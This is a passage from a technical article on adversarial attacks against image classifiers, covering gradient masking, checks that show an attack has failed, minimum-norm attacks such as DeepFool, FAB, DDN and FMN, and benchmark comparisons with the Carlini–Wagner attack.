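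The first is an operation without a usable gradient, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Suppose the linear classifier from the earlier examples rounds each of its four input values to one decimal place. Raising a value from 0.50 to 0.51 then has no effect, so every entry of the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the input. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) fixes this by keeping the rounding when it computes the logits but ignoring it when it computes the gradient. The gradient is then (3, 1, 1, 1) again, and a fast gradient step of 0.3 raises all four values to 0.8, where the margin is +0.6. For operations that change the image more, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly.

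The attack was far less effective when Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function to compute the logits as well as the gradient, and against one defence it did not work at all.

Randomness is the second cause. If a defence resizes the image at random, a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that drops random neurons.

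Third, some defences run a long computation before classifying, such as rebuilding the image with a generative model. Gradients passed back through hundreds of steps tend to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. The attacker can instead search over the generative model's inputs, or treat the rebuilding as if it left the image unchanged, as with rounding.

Athalye and colleagues applied these repairs to nine defences that the ICLR 2018 conference had accepted, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The adapted attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Four of the results were:

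| Defence | Cause of the masking | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | Operations without gradients, some of them random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Rebuilds the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

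The attack succeeded 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse because it weakened the attack that supplied the training examples, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

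### Signs that the attack failed

A failed attack and a robust model both produce high robust accuracy, so a tester needs other evidence to tell them apart. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collected warning signs from defences that had turned out to be broken. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned several of these signs into automatic checks.

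An attack with no distance limit should always succeed, because it can turn the image into a genuine picture of another class. If it fails on some images, the usual causes are gradients that have rounded to zero and a search stuck in a flat region of the loss. The tester should check the size of the gradient first. If it is zero, the remedy is to use logits or BPDA. Otherwise, a different loss or more random starts may help.

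Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six defended models from leading conferences, with ten images for each, and the check failed on every model. For five of them, the attack got stuck on two to five of the ten images. The sample is small, and getting stuck at unlimited distance doesn't prove that the robust accuracy at 8/255 is wrong. The evidence is clearer for the sixth model, which came from the confidence-calibrated training of Stutz and colleagues, because the attack failed on all ten images. The model's measured robust accuracy was 90%, about the same as its accuracy on unaltered images, so the attack had achieved almost nothing. Stutz and colleagues had already found confident errors on most CIFAR-10 images with an attack suited to their defence.

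An iterative attack should never do worse than a single-step attack, because it can do everything a single step can. If it does, its steps may be too large, or it may be stuck at a local minimum near the original image. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each iteration for a single image. If the loss being minimised jumps up and down instead of falling, a smaller step may help. If the gradient near the original image is misleading, the attacker can start from random points.

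A success rate that stays flat or falls as the budget grows points to a problem with the search, because every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. The remedies are the same as for a stuck search. Some results are impossible for any model, such as beating random guessing at an L∞ budget of 0.5. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can raise the median adversarial distance to 9 or more.

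**A black-box attack that beats the white-box attack** strongly suggests gradient masking, because an attacker who knows the weights can also run any black-box attack. In the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, examples made on another model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. The tester should find the images on which only the black-box attack works, look for the component that hides the gradient, and apply BPDA or averaging to it.

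Several kinds of black-box attack can help check a gradient attack. Some estimate the gradient from the model's probabilities, others need only the predicted label, and a transfer attack uses adversarial examples made for a similar undefended model. Random noise is the simplest test. If a few hundred thousand random perturbations include an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improving. Finding nothing with these tests is not conclusive, since randomised defences also defeat most attacks that estimate gradients from outputs.

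If doubling the number of iterations raises the success rate, the attack had not finished, and the tester should keep increasing the number until the rate levels off. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, but in some cases a million were necessary. A rate that has levelled off is harder to interpret, because the search may have converged or got stuck. A zero gradient, or better results from a random start, would show that it is stuck.

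An attack may also fail because of a bug in its code. Pintor and colleagues found that projected gradient descent in Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks returned the last image of the search, even if that image no longer fooled the model and an earlier one had. Saving the best image found so far, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, fixes this. Other bugs can help the attacker, as with the accumulating perturbations that Fort discovered.

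Pintor and colleagues then re-tested seven defences, most of them already known to be weak, on 100 images each. They compared the original attack with a repaired one and with two runs of Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. One run used cross-entropy and the other used the logit difference divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The robust accuracies were:

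| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients rounded to zero | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | Very noisy gradients | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
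| Detector based on nearby predictions | Search too short, with tiny gradients | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Search stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither loss was reliable on its own. Cross-entropy failed completely on distillation, where the logit ratio worked, but the logit ratio did much worse than cross-entropy on three of the other defences. For deep neural rejection, all the scores were nearly equal on unusual inputs, so the ratio's denominator was close to zero. If a strong attack fails with its default settings, an evaluator therefore still needs to find out why.

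When an attack fails, Carlini and colleagues recommend removing parts of the defence to find the cause. If the defence is random, the tester can fix one random choice and attack that. If the attack still fails, randomness didn't stop it, and the attack probably has a fault. The attack should also succeed on a similar model without the defence. Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies their checklist, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not.

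### Recent re-evaluations

The same faults have continued to appear. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of its code. Sabre's developers took an "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective existing attack for each image, and left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. They also left out gradient-free attacks and random noise because their assumed attacker used gradients, but the purpose of these tests is to check whether the gradients work.

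Gradients can round to zero even on undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that read marks on voting ballots and found that some were so confident that their gradients vanished in ordinary computer arithmetic, much as on distilled networks. Auto-PGD's results on one of the networks also did not improve steadily as the budget grew. A modified logit ratio overcame the problem.

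*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. With one compression model, Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.8% under a white-box attack but 48.8% under a black-box attack, a clear sign of gradient masking. BPDA reduced accuracy to 10.9% when it treated the compression as the identity, and to 1.0% when it used a trained network as the stand-in.

Compression models that produce more realistic images lost little accuracy under the same adapted attacks. Attacks using the models' true gradients were usually the most effective or close to it, which is evidence against gradient masking. But at a perturbation budget of 16/255, attacks using the trained stand-in sometimes did better, so the evidence is weaker at that budget.

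A similar problem has affected tests of defences based on diffusion models, which remove noise from an image step by step. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the DiffBreak study found that existing tests had computed incorrect gradients through those steps, and it supplied a correct method. The review also cites work that attributes overestimated robustness in TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to masking that appears under certain training settings.

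## Other ways to find the smallest perturbation

The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a complete optimisation for each value of *c* and discards most of the results. It also has no L1 version, depends heavily on its learning rate, and starts at the original image, where a defence may have flattened the gradient. Later minimum-norm attacks each remove one or more of these weaknesses. Knowing how they work also helps a tester choose attacks that differ from each other, because, as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, many attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail on the same defences.

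### Stepping to a linear boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced a year before the Carlini–Wagner attack, has no penalty and no constant *c*. It treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates where the decision boundary would then lie, and steps there. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the L2 update for a true class *s* and another class *l*:

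$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\frac{|z_l-z_s|}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad w=\nabla z_l-\nabla z_s$$

At each step, DeepFool picks the class with the smallest $|z_l-z_s|/\|w\|_2$, which is the estimated distance to that class's boundary. For example, it prefers a class whose logit trails by 2 with a gradient of length 4, an estimated 0.5 away, to one whose logit trails by 1 with a gradient of length 1, an estimated 1 away. Comparing the classes takes a backward pass for each.

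In the linear example with four values at 0.5, the margin is −1.2 and *w* is (3, 1, 1, 1), so DeepFool's step is 1.2/12 times *w*, or (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). This single step is the exact minimum perturbation. A real network needs several steps, and DeepFool stops at the first one that changes the label.

The weakness is that each step is calculated from the current image without using the original. Suppose the perturbation has reached (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where the margin is −0.6. The next step adds (0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and reaches the boundary at (0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). This perturbation has length 0.361 instead of 0.346. On a curved boundary, the extra length can accumulate over several steps.

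The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, corrects this. It finds the point on the linear boundary nearest the current image and the point nearest the original image, then moves to a weighted average of the two. If the current image is at distance *a* from the boundary and the original at distance *b*, the original's point gets a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*), up to a cap. In the example, the distances are 0.173 and 0.346, so without a cap the weight would be one third and the average would be (0.267, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133), with a length of 0.353.

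FAB also applies the pixel range when it finds these points, whereas DeepFool clips afterwards. If the margin in the example started at −2.2, DeepFool would raise the first value by 0.55, then clip the increase to 0.5, leaving the margin at −0.15. FAB would raise the other three values further to make up the difference.

After each success, FAB moves the image 10% of the way back towards the original and continues. It has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result. Like DeepFool, it needs a backward pass for every class at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes, so a variant for ImageNet targets one candidate class at a time.

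### An L1 term in the objective

EAD, the elastic-net attack, keeps the Carlini–Wagner objective and adds the L1 norm:

$$\text{minimise } c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\|\delta\|_2^2+\beta\|\delta\|_1$$

The squared L2 term hardly affects small changes. Its gradient for a change of 0.001 is only 0.002, so the search leaves many tiny changes in place. The L1 term pushes every change toward zero with the same strength β, however small the change is, and can make it exactly zero.

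Ordinary gradient descent handles the L1 penalty badly, because the penalty's constant pull makes small values jump back and forth across zero. EAD therefore uses FISTA, which applies the gradient only to the smooth terms. It then shrinks every change towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that to zero.

The solution depends on the size of β. In the linear example, β = 0.4 or more gives (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which has the smallest possible L1 size, 0.4. With β = 0.05, the value Matyasko and Chau (2021) used in their tests in *PDPGD*, the solution is (0.3125, 0.0875, 0.0875, 0.0875), whose L1 size of 0.575 is only slightly below the 0.6 of the L2 solution. EAD adds a norm that Carlini and Wagner did not cover, but it still needs the search over *c*.

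### Separating direction from length

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) removes that search. Rony and colleagues replaced the penalty on distance with a rule that sets the length of the perturbation directly, so the gradient determines only its direction. If the current image fools the model, the next perturbation is slightly shorter, and if not, it is slightly longer.

One step of the untargeted attack, starting from the image $x_{k-1}$, has four parts. First, the attack computes the gradient *g* of the cross-entropy loss for the true class and adds a step of length α in that direction:

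$$\delta_k=(x_{k-1}-x)+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Next, it updates the length:

$$\varepsilon_k=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } x_{k-1}\text{ fools the model}\\(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It then rescales the perturbation to that length and clips the pixel values:

$$x_k=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(x+\varepsilon_k\,\frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2}\right)$$

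Finally, it saves $x_k$ if the image fools the model and is closer to the original than any earlier success. A targeted attack uses the target's loss and reverses the sign of *g*. (The printed pseudocode adds each step to the perturbation before rescaling, but the accompanying text starts from the current image, as here.)

DDN normally starts at the original image. In the linear example its direction would then be exactly right after one step, and only the length would remain to be found. To show both parts at work, suppose instead that it starts from a fast gradient step of 0.25, with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1:

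| Step | Length ε | First value's change | Each other value's change | Margin | Next length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | +0.30 | shorter |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.280 | 0.203 | +0.25 | shorter |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.287 | 0.165 | +0.16 | shorter |
| 3 | 0.365 | 0.279 | 0.135 | +0.04 | shorter |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.264 | 0.113 | −0.07 | longer |

The ratio of the first change to the others rises from 1 to 2.3, approaching the ideal ratio of 3. Step 4 fails because no perturbation shorter than 0.346 can reach the boundary. Step 5 lengthens the perturbation to 0.361 and succeeds, with a result closer to the original than that of step 3.

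Once the direction has settled, the perturbation's length moves back and forth across the boundary. One decrease and one increase together multiply the length by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², so with γ = 0.05 each pair reduces it by only 0.25%, although each single step changes it by 5%.

Rony and colleagues started with ε = 1 and γ = 0.05 and reduced α gradually from 1 to 0.01. They chose γ so that 100 reductions in a row would shrink the length to about 0.006, small enough to find an adversarial example that differs by one level in one pixel value.

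DDN sets the perturbation's length using only the predicted label and rescales the gradient to length 1, so it can use cross-entropy, which worked poorly as a penalty for Carlini and Wagner. But rescaling can't recover a gradient that has rounded to zero, as happens on a distilled network.

### Extending the idea to other norms

DDN works only in L2. Its rescaling step stretches short perturbations and shrinks long ones, which Pintor and colleagues found unsuitable for other norms, especially sparse ones. In L0, rescaling has no effect on a perturbation's size, because multiplying by a constant doesn't change how many values the perturbation alters.

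The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) treats ε as an upper limit on the size of the perturbation. After each gradient step, it reduces the perturbation only if it exceeds that limit. In L∞, FMN clips each change to between −ε and ε. In L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation, and in L0 it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. L1 needs a slightly longer calculation to find the nearest allowed point. FMN also uses the logit difference as its loss in place of cross-entropy.

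Before its first success, FMN estimates how large ε needs to be by treating the network as linear. It divides the remaining margin by the size of the gradient, measured in the "dual" norm, and adds the result to the current perturbation size. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are each other's. In the linear example, the margin to make up is 1.2:

| Norm of the perturbation | Size of the gradient (3, 1, 1, 1) in the dual norm | Estimated ε |
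|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| L2 | 3.46 | 0.346 |
| L∞ | 6 | 0.2 |

All three estimates are exact here. On a real network they are only a starting point, so after its first success FMN raises or lowers ε by a small fraction, as DDN does. That fraction shrinks during the run, which reduces oscillation across the boundary. Pintor and colleagues also let the attack start from an image of another class, after a ten-step binary search for the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that starts with no limit on the perturbation's size, so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

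APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies the same idea to Auto-PGD. Rony and colleagues had used a binary search over budgets to find minimum distances with Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, which required more than 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes per image.

APGDmin changes the budget within a single run. It takes its first budget from the same linear estimate as FMN, then reduces the budget towards the best distance after a success and increases it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the budget. At checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example so far. For L1, it keeps Auto-PGD's sparse steps, which change only some pixel values at a time. It also keeps Auto-PGD's exact projection onto images that satisfy both the L1 budget and the pixel range.

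### Adjusting the penalty during the search

Another way to avoid the outer loop is to keep the penalty but change its weight at every step, raising it while the attack fails and lowering it once the attack succeeds.

ALMA, from a later paper by Rony and colleagues, bases this on the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. Let *y* be the true class's lead over its strongest rival, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. It is positive while the attack is failing. ALMA minimises the distance plus a penalty *P*(*y*) that depends on a weight μ and a steepness ρ:

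$$P(y)=\begin{cases}\mu y+\mu\rho y^2+\tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2y^3 & \text{if } y\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{\mu y}{1-\rho y} & \text{if } y<0\end{cases}$$

The new weight is the slope of this curve at the current *y*. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.125 at *y* = 0.5 and 0.44 at *y* = −0.5, so the weight more than doubles when the attack is failing and falls by more than half when it is succeeding.

Such large changes made the search unstable, so ALMA averages the new weight with the old one. In a run of 1,000 steps, the old weight makes up 90% of the average, and the two updates become 1.11 and 0.94. On one MNIST digit, this averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and *y* has hardly improved over ten steps.

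ALMA does not project onto a region of fixed size, so it can minimise distances that have no simple projection. Rony and colleagues used it with CIEDE2000, which measures visible differences in colour, and LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them. The Carlini–Wagner attack can also use such distances, but only with its full search over *c*.

Matyasko and Chau describe their own attacks, PDGD and PDPGD, as a game between two players. One player changes the image to minimise a weighted sum of distance and misclassification loss. The other sets the weights, shifting weight towards the loss while the model is still right and towards the distance once it is wrong. Unlike ALMA, this update depends only on whether the attack is succeeding, not on how far it is from success. (The printed objective applies the penalty when the model is already wrong, which contradicts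 the explanation beside it.)

PDGD follows the gradient of the whole weighted sum, which works for L2. It converges slowly for L1 and cannot handle L0, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. PDPGD therefore takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a "proximal" step, a formula that reduces the chosen norm without straying far from the current perturbation. EAD's shrinking step is the L1 case. With a strength of 0.02, the proximal step changes (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) as follows:

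| Norm | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.28, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | lowers only the largest change |
| L2 | (0.283, 0.094, 0.094, 0.094) | shrinks all changes in proportion |
| L1 | (0.28, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08) | shrinks all changes by the same amount |
| L0 | (0.3, 0, 0, 0) | removes every change below 0.2 |

For colour images, the L0 version can remove a pixel's three values together, which matches how Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels.

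### Following the decision boundary

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the model already puts in another class, such as the nearest one in the dataset. It runs a binary search of up to ten steps between this image and the original to find a point on the decision boundary, then moves along the boundary towards the original.

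If *x′* is the current image and *M* its margin, each move *s* solves a small problem of its own:

$$\text{minimise } \|x'+s-x\| \quad\text{such that } M+\nabla M\cdot s=0,\;\; \|s\|_2\le r,\;\; x'+s\in[0,1]^n$$

The equation keeps the new image on the boundary, to a linear approximation, and the limit *r* keeps the move short enough for that approximation to hold. In the linear example, suppose the attack is at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which is on the boundary and 0.4 from the original. The boundary point closest to the original is (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which is 0.2 from the attack's current position. With *r* = 0.05, the attack reaches it in four moves, and the margin stays at zero throughout.

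This route avoids the region around the original image, where a very confident network may have no usable gradient. The attack also has only *r* to tune. Brendel and colleagues found that changing *r* by a factor of 100 from its best value worsened results by less than 15%, while changing the Carlini–Wagner learning rate by a factor of ten worsened them by almost 50%.

Researchers disagree about how much the extra problem at each step slows the attack. Brendel and colleagues, who wrote their own solvers, report little effect on running time, while Matyasko and Chau say the increase is significant. In Matyasko and Chau's CIFAR-10 tests, with 1,000 steps and a Foolbox implementation for each attack, the boundary attack took 1,327 seconds and DDN took 165. Comparing the two by number of steps alone would therefore make the boundary attack look faster than it is, at least in that implementation.

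*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes the Boundary Attack, an older attack with a similar name. It also starts from a misclassified image, but it uses only the model's predicted labels and proposes random moves instead of using gradients.

### A smooth count of changed values

The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack runs its L2 attack over and over, freezing a few more pixels each time. σ-zero replaces this procedure with a single search. Instead of the number of changed values, it minimises a smooth approximation, together with a misclassification loss:

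$$\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Unlike the true count, this sum has a gradient that can push small changes towards zero. Those changes may never reach exactly zero, so after each step σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the attack is succeeding and lowers it when the attack is failing, much as DDN adjusts the length of its perturbation.

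### Comparing the mechanisms

Cinà and colleagues point out that the number of steps is a poor measure of how much computation an attack needs, because the number of passes through the network per step varies widely between attacks. A hundred steps of DDN take 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while a hundred steps of FAB on a ten-class problem take 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

The table gives passes per image for one starting point. The figures for Carlini–Wagner, EAD, FAB, DDN, FMN and ALMA come from Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, in which Carlini–Wagner had up to 10,000 steps for each *c* and EAD up to 1,000. The figure for the boundary attack is the number of queries Brendel and colleagues report it needed to come close to its final L2 distance. The other figures follow from the settings in published tests.

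| Attack | Norms | How it trades distance against success | Outer search? | Typical passes, forward / backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | L0, L2, L∞ | Penalty with a fixed weight *c* | Yes, over *c* | 78,000 / 78,000 (L2) |
| EAD | L1 | The same, with an added L1 term | Yes, over *c* | 4,300 / 2,100 |
| DeepFool | L2, L∞ | Steps to a linear boundary and stops at the first success | No | up to 100 / 1,000 with ten classes |
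| FAB | L1, L2, L∞ | Steps to a linear boundary, with a pull towards the original | No | 201 / 1,000 with ten classes |
| DDN | L2 | Sets the length, then adjusts it after every step | No | 100 to 1,000 of each |
| FMN | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Limits the size, then adjusts the limit after every step | No | 100 to 1,000 of each |
| APGDmin | L1, L2, L∞ | Adjusts Auto-PGD's budget during the run | No | 500 of each |
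| ALMA | L1, L2, other distances | Adjusts the penalty weight by how far the attack is from success | No | 100 to 1,000 of each |
| PDGD | L2 | Adjusts the penalty weight by success or failure | No | 500 of each |
| PDPGD | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | The same, with a proximal step for the norm | No | 500 of each |
| Boundary attack (2019) | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Stays on the boundary while reducing the distance | No, but needs a misclassified starting image | 10 to 20 queries (L2) |
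| σ-zero | L0 | Smooth count of changes, with an adjustable threshold | No | 500 of each |

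## How the attack compares with fast gradient methods in experiments

Whether the Carlini–Wagner attack beats the fast gradient methods depends on the norm, whether the attacker needs the network to output one particular class, and how much computation each attack gets. It did well in the 2016 comparison, where its inventors chose how long it ran, but much worse in a later benchmark that limited every attack to the same number of passes through the network.

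### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. They wrote their own versions of the fast gradient methods and searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class. For the repeated method, they fixed the step size at 1/256. An attack counted as successful if it reached the target class at any distance. The table gives the average L∞ distance over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

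| Dataset | Target | One step | Repeated steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| MNIST | Random | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MNIST | Hardest | none (0%) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 | 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | Any wrong class | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
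| ImageNet | Random | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 |
| ImageNet | Least likely class | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 |

With random targets on ImageNet, the single-step fast gradient method reached the target on about 20 of the 1,000 images. Allowing larger perturbations would not have helped, because the search could already try them. A single step moves the image along only one line, which may never enter the region classified as the target. When any wrong class was acceptable, the method succeeded on at least 99% of images in all three datasets.

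The repeated-step version of the fast gradient method came much closer to the Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST, and for the two harder kinds of target on CIFAR-10, its distances were only 8% to 21% larger. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, its distance was smaller, at 0.0078 against 0.0092 for Carlini–Wagner. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones. The body of the paper describes the L∞ attack as "comparable in quality" to prior work but more often successful, which fits the results better. The Carlini–Wagner L∞ search lowers its threshold by 10% at a time, so it can stop up to 11% above a distance it could have reached, which may explain part of the 18% gap for the easiest CIFAR-10 target.

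On ImageNet, the results for reaching any wrong class do not distinguish the attacks, because they all reach a distance of 0.004, which is one level out of 255 and the smallest change an image file can store. With random targets, the Carlini–Wagner attack has a clear lead, but the fixed step size of 1/256 may have limited the iterative fast gradient method. A perturbation of 0.006 is only about one and a half such steps, and Carlini and Wagner did not report results with finer steps.

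They did not test a fast gradient method in L2. Their comparison there was with DeepFool, which needed larger changes to reach any wrong class:

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 2.8 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner result for each image is the smallest perturbation found by nine targeted attacks. DeepFool ran only once per image and stopped at its first success, so some of the Carlini–Wagner attack's advantage comes from extra computation.

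For L0, Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. The better of the saliency map attack's two versions changed 17 pixels on average for the easiest MNIST target, compared with 8.5 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. For the hardest CIFAR-10 target, the figures were 150 and 24. Carlini and Wagner list the saliency map attack as failing on every ImageNet photograph because it required too much computation to run. It compares pairs of pixel values, which would take about 2³⁶ operations per step on images of that size.

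The Carlini–Wagner attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, and about 10 times slower than repeated gradient steps. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact times because some implementations processed many images in parallel and others did not. At that ratio, a tester could run repeated gradient steps from ten random starting points in the time one Carlini–Wagner attack takes, but the 2016 comparison did not include this test.

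### The same number of passes for every attack

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward and backward passes. An attack that needs one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. The benchmark code puts a wrapper around the model to count the passes. Once an attack reaches its limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without getting any more information from the model. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example that passes through it, so that example isn't lost if the attack's own code returns only the last image.

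The tests covered five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, and any wrong class counted as a success. For fixed-budget attacks such as the fast gradient methods, the benchmark doubled or halved ε until it had one budget that failed and one that worked, then narrowed the gap by binary search. The whole search had to fit within the 2,000 passes.

The score compares two curves of robust accuracy against ε. One comes from the attack, and the other uses the smallest distance that any tested attack found on each image. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and let ε₀ be the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. If *A* is the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀, then

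$$\text{score}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

An attack that matches the best-known distance on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. Suppose a model correctly classifies three images with best-known distances of 1, 2 and 3, so ε₀ is 3. The area under the best curve is the average distance, 2. Another attack finds distances of 1.2 and 2.4 and fails on the third image, which counts as a distance of 3. Its area is 2.2, and its score is (3 − 2.2)/(3 − 2) = 80%.

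If the best-known distance for the third image were 10 and everything else stayed the same, the score would rise to 96%, even though the attack's distances would still be 20% too large on the first two images and it would still fail on the third. One very robust image can push every attack's score towards 100%, so the scores rank attacks on the same model but do not measure how far their perturbations exceed the best-known distances.

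### Results in L∞

On CIFAR-10, a version of Auto-PGD that targets several wrong classes in turn had the highest average score, 97.6. Foolbox's repeated fast gradient steps scored 94.6. The worst Carlini–Wagner implementation, from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), scored 62.5, just below the 62.9 of a single fast gradient step with a search over ε. The single-step attack used about 60 passes per image, while ART's used almost 2,000.

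The averages hide large differences between models. The table adds the Carlini–Wagner implementation from AdvLib, another attack library.

| CIFAR-10 model | Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | Carlini–Wagner, ART | One step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.0 | 42.3 | 56.2 | 98.4 |
| Certified defence | 77.0 | 69.2 | 84.1 | 95.1 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.6 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 98.3 |
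| *k*-winners-take-all | 81.4 | 57.9 | 51.8 | 83.5 |
| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 94.9 | 81.1 | 60.3 | 98.0 |
| Average | 63.0 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 94.6 |

AdvLib's version did far better than a single step on the adversarially trained model. It also fooled the confidence-calibrated model on every image, but the perturbations were so large that it scored almost nothing there, which is the main reason its average is low.

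The near-tie between the Carlini–Wagner attack and a single step is also weak evidence because some scores in the benchmark's appendix cannot come from its scoring formula. On the undefended model, Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it can have "succeeded" only on images that the model already misclassified. It should score zero, but the appendix gives it 66. Its average over the five models is 61, almost the same as the Carlini–Wagner attack's. The scoring code seems to have scored some failed runs far too high. ART's Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 14% of images on average, so even its score of 62.5 may be too high.

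The comparison with the repeated-step gradient method is more reliable, because Foolbox's version of that method succeeded on at least 99.7% of images on every model. It outperformed both Carlini–Wagner implementations on all five models. On ImageNet it scored 98, close to the top attack's 99.2.

### Results in L2

In L2, the Carlini–Wagner attack did much better:

| CIFAR-10 model | Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | One step | Repeated steps | DDN |
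|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0 | 45.5 | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| Certified defence | 58.2 | 45.6 | 71.5 | 88.7 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 81.3 | 25.6 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 79.0 | 38.6 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 94.4 | 35.9 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Average | 81.8 | 38.2 | 88.3 | 92.9 |

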